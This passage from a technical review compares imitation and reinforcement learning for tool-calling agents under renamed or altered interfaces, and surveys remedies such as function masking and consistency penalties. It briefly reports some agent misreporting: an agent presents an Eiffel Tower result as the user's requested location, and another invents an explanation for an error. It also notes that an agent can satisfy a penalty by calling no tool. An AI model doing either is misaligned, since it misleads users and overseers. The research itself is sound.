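Reinforcement learning on a fixed interface gives an agent no more reason to read the action list than imitation does. Tajdini and colleagues point out that an agent that reads the list and one that recalls the action names from training earn the same reward. Suppose an agent in the original shop tries `press[Buy Now]`, gets an error and fails to buy the deodorant. Training then makes `press` less likely. But the list contains `click` in every training run, so the agent can avoid the mistake either by reading the list or by always writing `click`.

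Reinforcement learning may still create a weaker habit. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. In its simplest form, the update to the model follows

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

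where $a_{i,t}$ is what the model wrote at step $t$ of attempt $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is everything recorded before it. Behavioural cloning uses the same kind of sum, but over the expert's calls and with a weight of 1 for each.

Suppose the model already writes `click` in all eight attempts at a purchase. The weights $A_i$ add up to zero, so the updates that raise the probability of `click` and those that lower it largely cancel out. They don't cancel exactly, because the text before each `click` differs between attempts. In behavioural cloning, every recorded `click` raises the word's probability, so there is reason to expect reinforcement learning to strengthen action names less than cloning does.

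### Two ways of training a map agent

Lv and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 6,050 of their Beijing map questions and tested them on 880 others about places absent from training. Each question takes one to six calls to the 12 tools.

One copy imitated successful runs for 800 training steps. The other trained with GRPO for 280 steps. Its reward was weighted 80 per cent towards a correct answer and 20 per cent towards correct format. Both trained until their scores with the original tools levelled off.

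Each renaming test changes only one tool. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tests of the distance, coordinate and adult ticket-price tools.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Noise word | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Random identifier | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
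| Familiar name, old use forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |

The accuracy of the agent trained by reinforcement learning fell by about one point with synonyms and noise words, and by about five with random identifiers. The imitation agent lost more in every test, although nearly all of its loss with noise words came from one odd name, `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which lowered its accuracy to 66.9 per cent. The other two noise words each lowered it by less than a point.

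When random identifiers replaced the original names, the imitation agent lost 17 points and the untrained model lost 7. But the untrained model lost a larger share of its score, 24 per cent compared with 21, because it started much lower. The gain from training is a fairer measure. Imitation added 53 points with the original names and 43 with random identifiers, so the agent kept about four fifths of its gain. Reinforcement learning added 62 points with the original names and 64 with random identifiers, so that agent kept all of its gain.

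One printed run shows how the imitation agent can fail. The user asks for the distance between a pair of coordinates and a named place. The tool list contains `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the agent calls `search_map_coordinates`, the name from its training, and gets an error. It then calls the distance tool with coordinates that no tool had returned. Such failures must be rare with the new name, since the renaming hardly changed the agent's overall accuracy.

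These tests are fairly mild, because many questions don't need the renamed tool. In a harsher test, Lv and colleagues moved the whole task to a medical setting. They renamed all 12 tools and changed the questions and replies, but kept the dependencies between tools the same. The imitation agent's accuracy fell from 82.3 to 59.2 per cent, while the other trained agent's fell only from 91.4 to 87.8. The untrained model lost 2.5 points. This test changes much more than names, but the difference between the trained agents is large.

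Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The agent trained by reinforcement learning was again less sensitive to new names.

### Forbidden uses of familiar names

In the hardest of these tests, a familiar tool remains available, but its new description means it can no longer be used as before. For example, `search_map_coordinates` is now described as always returning the location of the Eiffel Tower. In one printed run, a trained agent calls it anyway and presents the result as the location of the place the user asked about.

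Lv and colleagues write that imitation makes agents rely on names more as training continues. The results for the ticket-price tool fit that claim poorly:

| Agent | Original description | Old use forbidden | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 20.6 | 70% |
| Imitation, 200 steps | 65.6 | 21.1 | 32% |
| Imitation, 800 steps | 82.3 | 40.8 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 40 steps | 54.0 | 44.2 | 82% |
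| Reinforcement learning, 280 steps | 91.4 | 64.3 | 70% |

The summary table gives the losses as percentages of each agent's original score, with 29.8% for the untrained model, and 67.7% and 50.4% for the imitation agent after 200 and 800 steps. In points, the losses are about 9, 44 and 41.

The imitation agent's robustness fell mostly in the first 200 steps and then partly recovered. The reinforcement-learning agent's robustness declined steadily. It kept a smaller share of its score as training went on and ended level with the untrained model.

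The rate of calls to the forbidden tool shows the same trends. It fell from 37.9 to 23.4 per cent between the two imitation checkpoints and rose from 1.0 to 4.8 per cent during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore also seems to build a habit of using the familiar name, but a much weaker one than imitation does.

The rate for the untrained model was only 1.6 per cent, yet the model lost nearly a third of its score. Most of that loss must have another cause, such as difficulty with the replacement tool. The same difficulty may explain part of the trained agents' losses, so this test measures attachment to names poorly unless one also checks which tool the agent called.

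### Error messages that name a replacement

The two trained agents differ most when a tool stops working and its error message names a replacement. For example, the error for `search_map_coordinates` directs the agent to `lookup_location_latlong`. Averaged over the three tools, the imitation agent's accuracy fell from 82.3 to 57.3 per cent, while that of the agent trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 91.4 to 89.1 per cent.

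Following the message takes an extra call. The agent trained by reinforcement learning went from an average of 2.7 calls per question to 3.1, while the imitation agent stayed at 2.9. The imitation agent seems to have mostly carried on as if the first call had worked.

Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly agents adapted, where 1 means the agent switched immediately. Depending on the tool, the imitation agent scored between 0.12 and 0.32, the agent trained by reinforcement learning between 0.99 and 1.00, and the untrained model between 0.72 and 1.00. The untrained model could therefore already follow such messages, and imitation removed most of this ability while reinforcement learning preserved it.

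Lv and colleagues print only one run of this test for the imitation agent, and in that run it does switch tools as instructed. The imitation agent fails more clearly in a related test. According to the error message in that test, the distance tool now requires `mode=3`, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning repeats its call with that value. The imitation agent makes up an explanation, that the new mode treats Point B as the main point, and looks up a phone number instead.

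The training data may explain this difference better than the training method does. The imitation agent copied runs in which every call succeeded, so it never saw an expert respond to an error. The reinforcement-learning agent made its own mistakes during training and received basic error codes, though no advice on how to fix the mistakes, so it had practice noticing when a call failed.

Its advantage also depended on tools returning a message it could read. When a tool returned an empty result with no explanation, each of the three agents kept about two thirds of its original score, even though another tool could have supplied the answer.

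### Interface dependence without an expert to copy

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also depend on their interface, which suggests that copying is not the whole problem. Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 3,920 function-calling examples, rewarding correct calls and correct format. Accuracy on the original interface rose from 63.7 to 73.3 per cent, but the average drop in accuracy under changed interfaces also grew, from 29.8 to 32.7 percentage points.

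Those changes include typos and added distractor tools, both of which hurt the model less after training than before. The larger average loss comes entirely from the tests in which a costlier or slower tool has the familiar name. The model's score on the changed interfaces still rose from 33.9 to 40.6 per cent.

Replacing the names with neutral identifiers is much closer to a pure renaming. It lowered the model's score by 2.2 points before training and 2.6 after, which is no clear change. In a newer model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the same replacement lowered the score by 2.2 points before training and only 0.2 after. The average drop across all the changed interfaces also shrank slightly, from 10.2 to 8.4 points.

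Familiar names still misled the smaller model after reinforcement learning. When the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool, the model called the right one in 29.6 per cent of cases with the original names and in 59.7 per cent with neutral identifiers, with the tools in the same order. Neutral identifiers had helped by a similar amount before reinforcement learning, so the model's reliance on familiar names seems to predate that training.

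Tajdini and colleagues also used RoTBench, a test that misspells, reverses or shuffles tool and argument names. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 36.3 to 28.4 per cent on tool lists with corrupted names. Accuracy also fell from 53.3 to 42.9 per cent on the clean list, so the decline was not specific to the corrupted names.

The evidence for dependence on a prompt format is stronger. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small models to move through a grid world and to do household tasks. They wrote the same information in four ways:

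- as separate lines, giving the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory
- as the same lines in a different order
- between tags, as in an XML file
- as ordinary prose

After training on the first format alone, two of the models completed more than 90 per cent of the household tasks in that format. Switching to another format lowered success by about 30 points in the worst cases. Training on all four formats made the results more even but lowered the peak.

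The software calculates how likely the model is to write each possible action and picks only from those, so these agents cannot fail by choosing the right action but writing an outdated name for it, such as `click`. The new format must therefore have led them to choose the wrong action.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts. In the smallest model, two different situations written in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical, while the same situation written in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. These values were almost the same before training, so reinforcement learning neither caused nor removed the separation by format.

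### Agents trained with a list of valid actions

BabyAI makes the available actions especially easy to read by giving the agent a new list of valid actions at every step, which WebShop, ALFWorld and TextCraft do not do. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested them in four others.

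After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the list and could not find valid actions without it.

Their other results make this explanation doubtful:

| Test environment | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.3 → 28.4 | 28.6 → 10.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 → 4.5 | 26.6 → 28.1 |
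| TextCraft | 14.5 → 16.8 | 33.6 → 39.3 |

The smaller model nearly doubled its WebShop score after training with the same kind of list. The larger one improved slightly in ALFWorld and TextCraft, which also lack the list. Xi and colleagues based their explanation on analysing the agents' behaviour and did not train a comparison agent without the list. Much besides the list changes, as in any held-out test.

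Averaged across all training environments, reinforcement learning raised scores in unfamiliar environments by only about 3 points. Gains in the training environment were much larger, such as 65 points for the 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. Agents trained this way seem to learn a lot that helps only in their training environment, but we can't tell from these results how much of it concerns the interface.

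Lv and colleagues found a similar limit when they reversed the order in which tools depend on one another. For example, a question might require finding a phone number before the coordinates. Both trained agents kept less than half of their accuracy, whereas the untrained model kept 69 per cent. Reinforcement learning had helped the agent stay accurate when names changed, but not when the order of steps changed.

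### The dispute over memorising and generalising

The comparison is part of a wider debate about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general method behind behavioural cloning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, in which the model follows directions through a city. They then changed the rules, giving picture cards new values in the card game and switching the navigation commands between compass directions and relative ones such as left and right.

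Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the new rules better, while those trained by imitation tended to keep applying the old ones. The results were similar when the researchers changed how the images looked. Changing the rules closely resembles renaming actions, because the models had trained under one fixed set of rules and could succeed in training without reading them. But the new navigation commands change more than names, since the correct turn now depends on which way the agent is facing.

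Chu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and found that they needed it to make the output format stable. The models that generalised well had therefore also learned by imitation.

Some researchers argue that the data matter as much as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that work with images and text, but proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the imitation examples. It also notes that smaller models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers sometimes match or beat those trained by reinforcement learning.

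GRPO itself works partly as a filter. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every weight $A_i$ is zero and the task has no effect on the model. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model solves only some of the time, while ordinary imitation uses every recorded run. This selection could account for some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning.

Varied training data address the problem of names more directly. Lv and colleagues found that imitation became much more robust when some training runs included renamed tools and errors that the agent had to correct. The agent still learned by copying, so copying alone can't have caused its earlier failures. Aissi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since their agents became dependent on one format without copying anyone.

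These results suggest that training on a single interface is the main problem and that imitation makes its effects worse. The role of imitation is less certain because the comparisons changed several things at once. Lv and colleagues' agents differed in whose runs they learned from and in whether those runs contained errors. The learning rate was also 30 times higher for imitation, and a high learning rate may favour simple habits.

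### Separating the training method from the data

A better experiment would start five copies of the same model on the same tasks:

| Training method | Runs used for training | Action names |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Successful expert runs without errors | Fixed |
| Imitation | Successful attempts saved from the reinforcement-learning agent, including corrected errors | Fixed |
| Reinforcement learning | All of the agent's own attempts | Fixed |
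| Imitation | Successful expert runs without errors | Changed from run to run |
| Reinforcement learning | All of the agent's own attempts | Changed from run to run |

The second copy learns by imitating much the same behaviour that the reinforcement-learning agent learns from. If it handles renamed actions as well as that agent, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the data. If it is as fragile as the copy trained on expert runs, the advantage came from how reinforcement learning weights good and bad attempts.

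The last two copies test the effect of training on a single interface. If changing the names during training makes the imitation agent as robust as the reinforcement-learning agent, this problem gives developers little reason to avoid imitation. If a large difference remains, imitation itself causes some of the harm, even when the names vary.

For a fair comparison, the copies should score similarly with the original names, and their learning rates should change the model by similar amounts. The final test should use names that none of the copies saw in training, because an agent trained on varied names could otherwise succeed by remembering several names for each action.

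## Training and deployment methods that reduce dependence on names

Developers can train an agent to depend less on names by hiding the original names, varying them, or penalising the agent for choosing differently under equivalent interfaces. They can also leave the agent unchanged and translate the names at deployment.

### Hiding the names during training

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, trained small function-calling models with a technique they call *function masking*. In each training example, they replaced the names of the functions and their parameters with random strings, both in the list of available functions and in the correct answer, but kept the descriptions. For example, a shop's `click(value)` might become `qX7b(m2Rk)`, still described as pressing a button on the page. They also randomised the default values of parameters and added these values to the descriptions,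 which made the descriptions more useful for producing the correct answer.

In ordinary training, a model can write `click` from habit or copy it from the list of action names, and both give the right answer. Masking changes the correct name each time, so a model that recalls a name from earlier examples has a high loss because it gives the correct name almost no probability. It can only lower the loss by copying a name from the list.

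Lin and colleagues tested their model, Hammer, by replacing the names in Seal-Tools, a tool-use benchmark, with random strings. An existing function-calling model, xLAM-1B-fc, did much worse after the change, while Hammer's performance fell far less. Hammer had been trained with names masked by random strings, so the test shows that masking worked as intended but not how the model handles other changes.

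The effect of masking is harder to isolate on ordinary benchmarks. Hammer-7B averaged 76.2 across five academic tests that use different naming styles, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B-fc. Lin and colleagues had also added 7,500 training examples in which no available function fits the request, which may account for some of the difference.

Masking also depends on the descriptions. In TextCraft, the word `get` was both the action's name and its explanation, so there was no separate description for a model to learn from. At deployment, a model trained with masking sees real names, including misleading ones, which it hasn't been trained to ignore.

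Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, used masking to train a model that judges each part of a function call as another model writes it. They masked the names in the training data so that the judging model would rely on the descriptions. They didn't separately test the judging model on renamed tools.

### Reformatted dialogues and invented environments

Agent-FLAN varies the form of the training data. Chen and colleagues turned the labelled thoughts and actions of expert runs into ordinary dialogue, adding prompts that ask for a particular format when one is needed. They also added examples in which the user asks for a tool the agent doesn't have, or wants a normal answer even though tools are available. These changes vary the format but not the action names, which may be why Agent-FLAN still lost 85 per cent of its score in the web shop with renamed actions.

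AgentRefine varies the environments themselves. Fu and colleagues had a strong language model invent environments, each with its own list of actions, and then play both the environment and the agent. A program checked the agent's calls against the list. When the program found a mistake, the strong model had to correct it in a later step. The trained model learned from the corrections, but the researchers left the mistaken steps out of the loss so that the model would not imitate them.

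This exposes the model to names that change from one environment to the next and to failed calls that need fixing, neither of which appears in a set of successful WebShop runs.

AgentRefine's performance did not drop when Fu and colleagues reworded the ALFWorld commands, unlike that of the two agents trained on ALFWorld. But when they renamed `go to`, AgentRefine only matched those agents, because it had not been trained on ALFWorld and performed much worse than them with the original commands. A developer whose interface won't change would get better results by training on ordinary ALFWorld trajectories.

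### Adding disturbed runs to the expert data

Lv and colleagues kept the expert runs for their map agent and disturbed some of them, a method they call *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*. If $D$ is the original set of runs and $\mathcal{G}$ the procedure that disturbs them, the new training set is

$$D' = (1-\alpha)\,D \;\cup\; \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disturbed runs, usually 0.3. There are three kinds of disturbance:

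- **Unexpected feedback.** A tool reports, for example, that it is out of date and names a replacement. The training run then continues with a call that follows this advice.
- **Unsolvable tasks.** A necessary tool fails, no other tool can do its job, and the run ends with the agent declining to answer.
- **Rewritten tools.** Another language model replaces tool names with synonyms or adds noise to them. It also rewrites the documentation.

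The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three numeric columns give the change in accuracy as a percentage of the original score, and the last gives the percentage of impossible tasks the agent declined.

| Disturbances in training | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Error names a replacement tool | Tool dependencies reversed | Impossible tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
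| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Rewritten tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

With all three disturbances, the loss from forbidding the old use of a familiar name falls from 50.4 to 4.1 per cent. Rewriting the tools achieves most of this improvement on its own, reducing the loss to 14.9 per cent. It changes documentation as well as names, so some of its benefit may come from practice at reading varied descriptions. The other two disturbances also reduce the loss, although neither involves renaming, perhaps because any break in the routine makes the agent attend more closely to the tool list.

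Some of these tests are close to the training data. The agent was trained to follow an error message to a replacement tool and to decline impossible tasks, and was then tested on both. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without using the test set's specific variations, but the general kinds overlap. The forbidden-name and reversed-dependency tests are better evidence that the training generalises.

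The size of the improvement is also a little uncertain. The agent trained with disturbances is listed as gaining 28.6 per cent in the forbidden-name test after 200 steps. Forbidding a tool shouldn't make the questions easier, so the gain is probably measured against the ordinarily trained agent's original score, which was still low at that point. If so, the figures combine robustness with any improvement in general ability.

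Gu and colleagues suggest changing the expert data in another way, by breaking complicated runs into simpler ones that each use a single tool. They haven't tested this, and the simpler runs would still contain the same fixed names.

### Penalising different choices under equivalent interfaces

Training on varied interfaces still scores every example separately. Tajdini and colleagues argue that an agent can therefore learn to succeed under each interface it has seen while keeping a shortcut that fails under a new one. Their method, *Cross-Interface Policy Regularization* (CIPR), shows the agent two versions of the same interface and penalises it for choosing different actions. It works as follows:

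1. **Replace the names.** Every tool and argument gets a neutral identifier, or *canonical name*. A weather tool called `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. Its description stays the same, and so do the values of its arguments.
2. **Build a changed copy.** Every tool gets a worse twin, for example one described as slower or deprecated. All tools then receive new identifiers, and the list is shuffled. Because the software makes these changes itself, it knows which tools in the two versions are equivalent.
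3. **Read off the probabilities.** At each point where the agent could call a tool, the software calculates how likely it is to choose each tool or to answer without one.
4. **Compare them.** The training loss goes up if equivalent tools have different probabilities in the two versions.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the canonical interface, and $q(a)$ the probability of the equivalent action under the changed one. Then

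$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

This is zero when the probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the shopping agent is looking at a page of deodorants and has two tools, one for clicking and one for searching. Under the canonical interface it clicks with probability 0.9 and searches with probability 0.1. When the identifiers change, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is

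$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

If training moves the second pair to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty falls to about 0.04. The software holds the canonical probabilities fixed during this comparison, so the penalty only moves the changed version's probabilities towards the canonical ones.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}}$$

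where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of two versions of the penalty. For $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}}$, the software takes one response, replaces the identifiers in it, and compares the probabilities at each decision. This version uses no twins, so the reasoning in the response remains valid. For $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}}$, the agent writes several new responses to each interface, and the software compares the average probabilities. The agent can then reason differently when the twins are present, but it should still choose the same tools.

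A twin has no equivalent in the canonical interface, so its $p(a)$ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. To avoid this, Tajdini and colleagues set a minimum of $10^{-12}$ for $p(a)$. A twin that the agent picks with probability 0.1 then adds $0.1\log(0.1/10^{-12})$, or about 2.5, to the penalty. This is eight times the whole penalty in the shopping example.

The penalty is low when the agent acts the same way under both interfaces, even if the action is wrong. For example, if the agent should click but searches with probability 0.9 under both interfaces, the penalty is zero. The ordinary task loss has to correct that mistake.

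The penalty can also miss a preference for an old name, because the calculation divides the probability of each tool name by the total for the tools on the list. If the model strongly favours writing `click`, which isn't on the list, but divides its remaining probability in the same way under both interfaces, the penalty doesn't detect the problem. The task loss has to remove this habit too, which it can do because the correct answers in training no longer contain `click`.

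### Function calling under unseen changes

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR with reinforcement learning on 2,501 function-calling questions. They made 13 kinds of change that the agents had not seen in training. Seven added typos or distracting tools, and six gave the familiar name to a more expensive or slower tool. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on the unchanged questions and the average over the changed ones.

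| Training | Names in the test | Qwen2.5 3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5 3B, changed | Qwen3.5 4B, unchanged | Qwen3.5 4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interface | Original | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| One interface | Canonical | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Varied interfaces | Canonical | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied interfaces and CIPR | Canonical | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

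For the smaller model, accuracy under the changes rises from 40.6 to 56.1 per cent. Of those 15.5 points, 8.9 come from hiding the names at test time, which requires no retraining, 4.7 from varying the training interfaces, and only 1.9 from the consistency penalty. For the newer model, hiding the names from an agent trained with them lowers accuracy by 3 points. The newer model benefits from canonical names only if it also trains with them.

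The penalty's benefit is fairly small and comes mostly from the tests with more expensive or slower tools. Tajdini and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs, so a second run could change a difference of one or two points.

Hiding names isn't enough, because a model can then choose tools by their position in the list. The researchers trained the smaller model on interfaces with one added tool and no shuffling. When the user asked for a cheap or fast option, the model chose correctly in 70.8 per cent of cases if the right tool came before its costlier or slower equivalent (its twin), and in 16.5 per cent if it came after. Shuffling the list without adding twins reversed the bias, with 36.3 per cent correct in the first order and 59.9 per cent in the second. Combining twins and shuffling with the penalty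 narrowed the gap, with 60.5 per cent correct in the first order and 46.9 per cent in the second.

Other tests are less favourable to CIPR. On RoTBench's corrupted tool lists, with canonical names, the newer model answered 39.7 per cent of questions correctly after CIPR and 49.0 per cent after training on varied interfaces alone. In simulated multi-turn customer service conversations for a shop, the CIPR model lost less when the interface changed than the model trained on one interface. But it scored lower on the original interface, at 57.3 compared with 66.7, and under every group of changes.

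CIPR also made the newer model slightly less likely to call a tool at all. In the tests where the user didn't state a preference for cheap or fast tools, the model made far fewer calls to the worse tool, but it failed to call any tool on 388 more of the 30,012 items. Tajdini and colleagues point out that an agent can partly satisfy the penalty this way, because calling nothing under either interface is perfectly consistent.

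### Retraining AgentLM-7B for the renamed shop

The same method had a much larger effect on AgentLM-7B, whose WebShop score collapses when its actions are renamed. Tajdini and colleagues used the released model as the teacher and trained a copy of it to match the teacher's choices. The teacher was given the original names, `search` and `click`, while the copy was given canonical names. They added the version of the penalty that relabels a fixed response, which also trained the copy to choose consistently when the identifiers changed. The training required no new shopping attempts by the agent.

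| Names in the test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (`find`, `press`) | 5.5 | 76.0 |
| Canonical, through an adapter | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 |

The result with synonyms is the most impressive, because the copy had trained with neutral identifiers, not with `find` and `press`, yet it recovered nearly all of the 78.9 that the released version scores with the original names. The collapse was therefore not a permanent limit of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and fixing it didn't require a better expert. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency penalty, because the copy also practised the task under canonical names, and that practice alone might have been enough to restore the score.

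Retraining with neutral identifiers made no difference when action names were swapped. A neutral identifier never contradicts what an action does, so the agent had no chance to learn that a name can be misleading. Training on some swapped names might teach the agent to rely on the descriptions instead, if the prompt describes each action clearly enough, but Tajdini and colleagues did not try this.

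The function-calling results show the same limit. With the original names visible, the smaller CIPR model correctly chose the cheaper or faster tool in 28.7 per cent of cases, about as often as the model trained on one interface (29.6 per cent). With canonical names and the tools in the same order, it did so in 60.5 per cent. The training had taught it to choose well when names carry no information, but it still followed a familiar name when one was available.

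### Why AgentLM-7B did well with neutral identifiers

The score of 75.7 before retraining is puzzling, since Gu and colleagues measured only 2.4 with `z1` and `z2`. Scores collapsed with synonyms in both studies, so a general difference between the two versions of the shop probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests treat old names differently. In PIPE, the wrapper blocks `click` and returns an error. The adapter that Tajdini and colleagues used translates `function_02` back into `click` and passes it to a shop that still uses the original names. They don't specify what happens if the agent writes `click` itself. If the adapter passes unknown names through unchanged, the call still works, and the agent can ignore the new names and keep using the old ones. That would explain why its score was only 3.2 points lower than with the original names.

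This is an inference, and there is at least one other possible explanation. `z2` may be harder for AgentLM to use because it looks less like the name of something to call than `function_02` does. In the Lomekwi game, the form of a label alone made a very large difference. But GPT-3.5 had no trouble with `z1` and `z2` in the same shop, so any such difficulty would have to be specific to AgentLM.

A simple check would be to count how often the agent writes `click` behind the adapter, or to rerun the test with the old names blocked. Until then, the 75.7 is poor evidence that the released AgentLM-7B can use unfamiliar names, because it may never have used them. The 76.0 with synonyms after retraining is less affected by this problem, because the released model collapsed in that test, which suggests that the old names no longer worked there.

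### Translating names at deployment

The unmodified agent scored 75.7 when it acted through an adapter, so someone who only wants the agent to keep working hardly needs to know which explanation is right.

An even simpler adapter would translate the new names into the old ones. If the shop renames `click` to `press`, the adapter changes `press` back to `click` in the prompt and turns the agent's `click[Buy Now]` into `press[Buy Now]` before it reaches the shop. PIPE's wrapper does almost the same thing in the opposite direction. With the adapter, the agent sees the interface it trained on, so if the renaming preserves the task, its score stays the same, which no training method in this area can guarantee.

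There is therefore a good case that a fixed interface and an adapter are enough for many agents. A company that runs one agent in one web shop controls the software between them, and updating a two-line translation table takes much less work than retraining a model. On this view, competent engineers would prevent the situation that a renaming test creates. The test still provides evidence about what the agent learned, but the fragility it measures needn't appear in use.

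The case for an adapter to the old names is weaker when nobody knows the translation. Someone has to establish that `press` does what `click` did, and a mistake could be worse than having no adapter. If the table translates `click` into the wrong action, the shop accepts the call and the agent gets no error about an unknown name. Some changes also have no one-to-one translation, as when a provider splits a tool in two or adds a tool the agent has never used. An agent that chooses among tools from many providers will regularly meet such cases.

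A canonical-name adapter avoids part of this problem. It numbers the tools on the list, so it doesn't have to match each new tool to an old one. It also hides misleading names, including swapped ones, from the agent. But the agent then has to work out what each tool does from its description, and an agent trained with ordinary names may do this poorly. On RoTBench's clean tool lists, where the original names are informative, canonical names lowered the untrained Qwen3.5 model's accuracy from 53.3 to 42.9 per cent. They raised it from 32.9 to 43.3 per cent at the level of corruption that includes shuffled tool names.

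Either kind of adapter also has to find every mention of a name. Tajdini and colleagues replace names in the user's request and earlier turns as well as in the tool list. Mentions of a name like `religion.get_origin` are easy to find, but when the name is an everyday word such as `get` or `open`, an adapter may replace the word where it wasn't meant as an action name and damage the description the agent now depends on.

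### Tools that change over time

An adapter works only while its translation table is up to date, and providers don't always announce changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, proposed training agents to discover such changes themselves. In their method, ToolEVO, the agent practises in an environment whose tools may no longer match the descriptions it was given. When a call fails, the agent has to work out from the response what has changed, try again, and update its record of how the tool works.

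ToolEVO collects this practice using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several possible next steps, follows them to see how they turn out, and explores the promising ones further. An agent can therefore try an outdated call and several possible corrections from the same point in a task. The researchers also built ToolQA-D, a benchmark with changing tools, to measure how well agents adapt.

Tajdini and colleagues group ToolEVO with methods that vary the training data, but it addresses a harder situation than most renaming tests do. PIPE gives the agent a correct list of the new names, so the agent can avoid failed calls by reading it. ToolEVO is meant for cases where the list may be wrong, so even careful reading may lead the agent to make an outdated call.

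This approach depends on feedback that reveals the change. A shop that returns the message "Use press instead" gives the agent all the information it needs. The calendar service that Xu and colleagues tested gave no such feedback, so an agent that waits for an error would never look for the new field.
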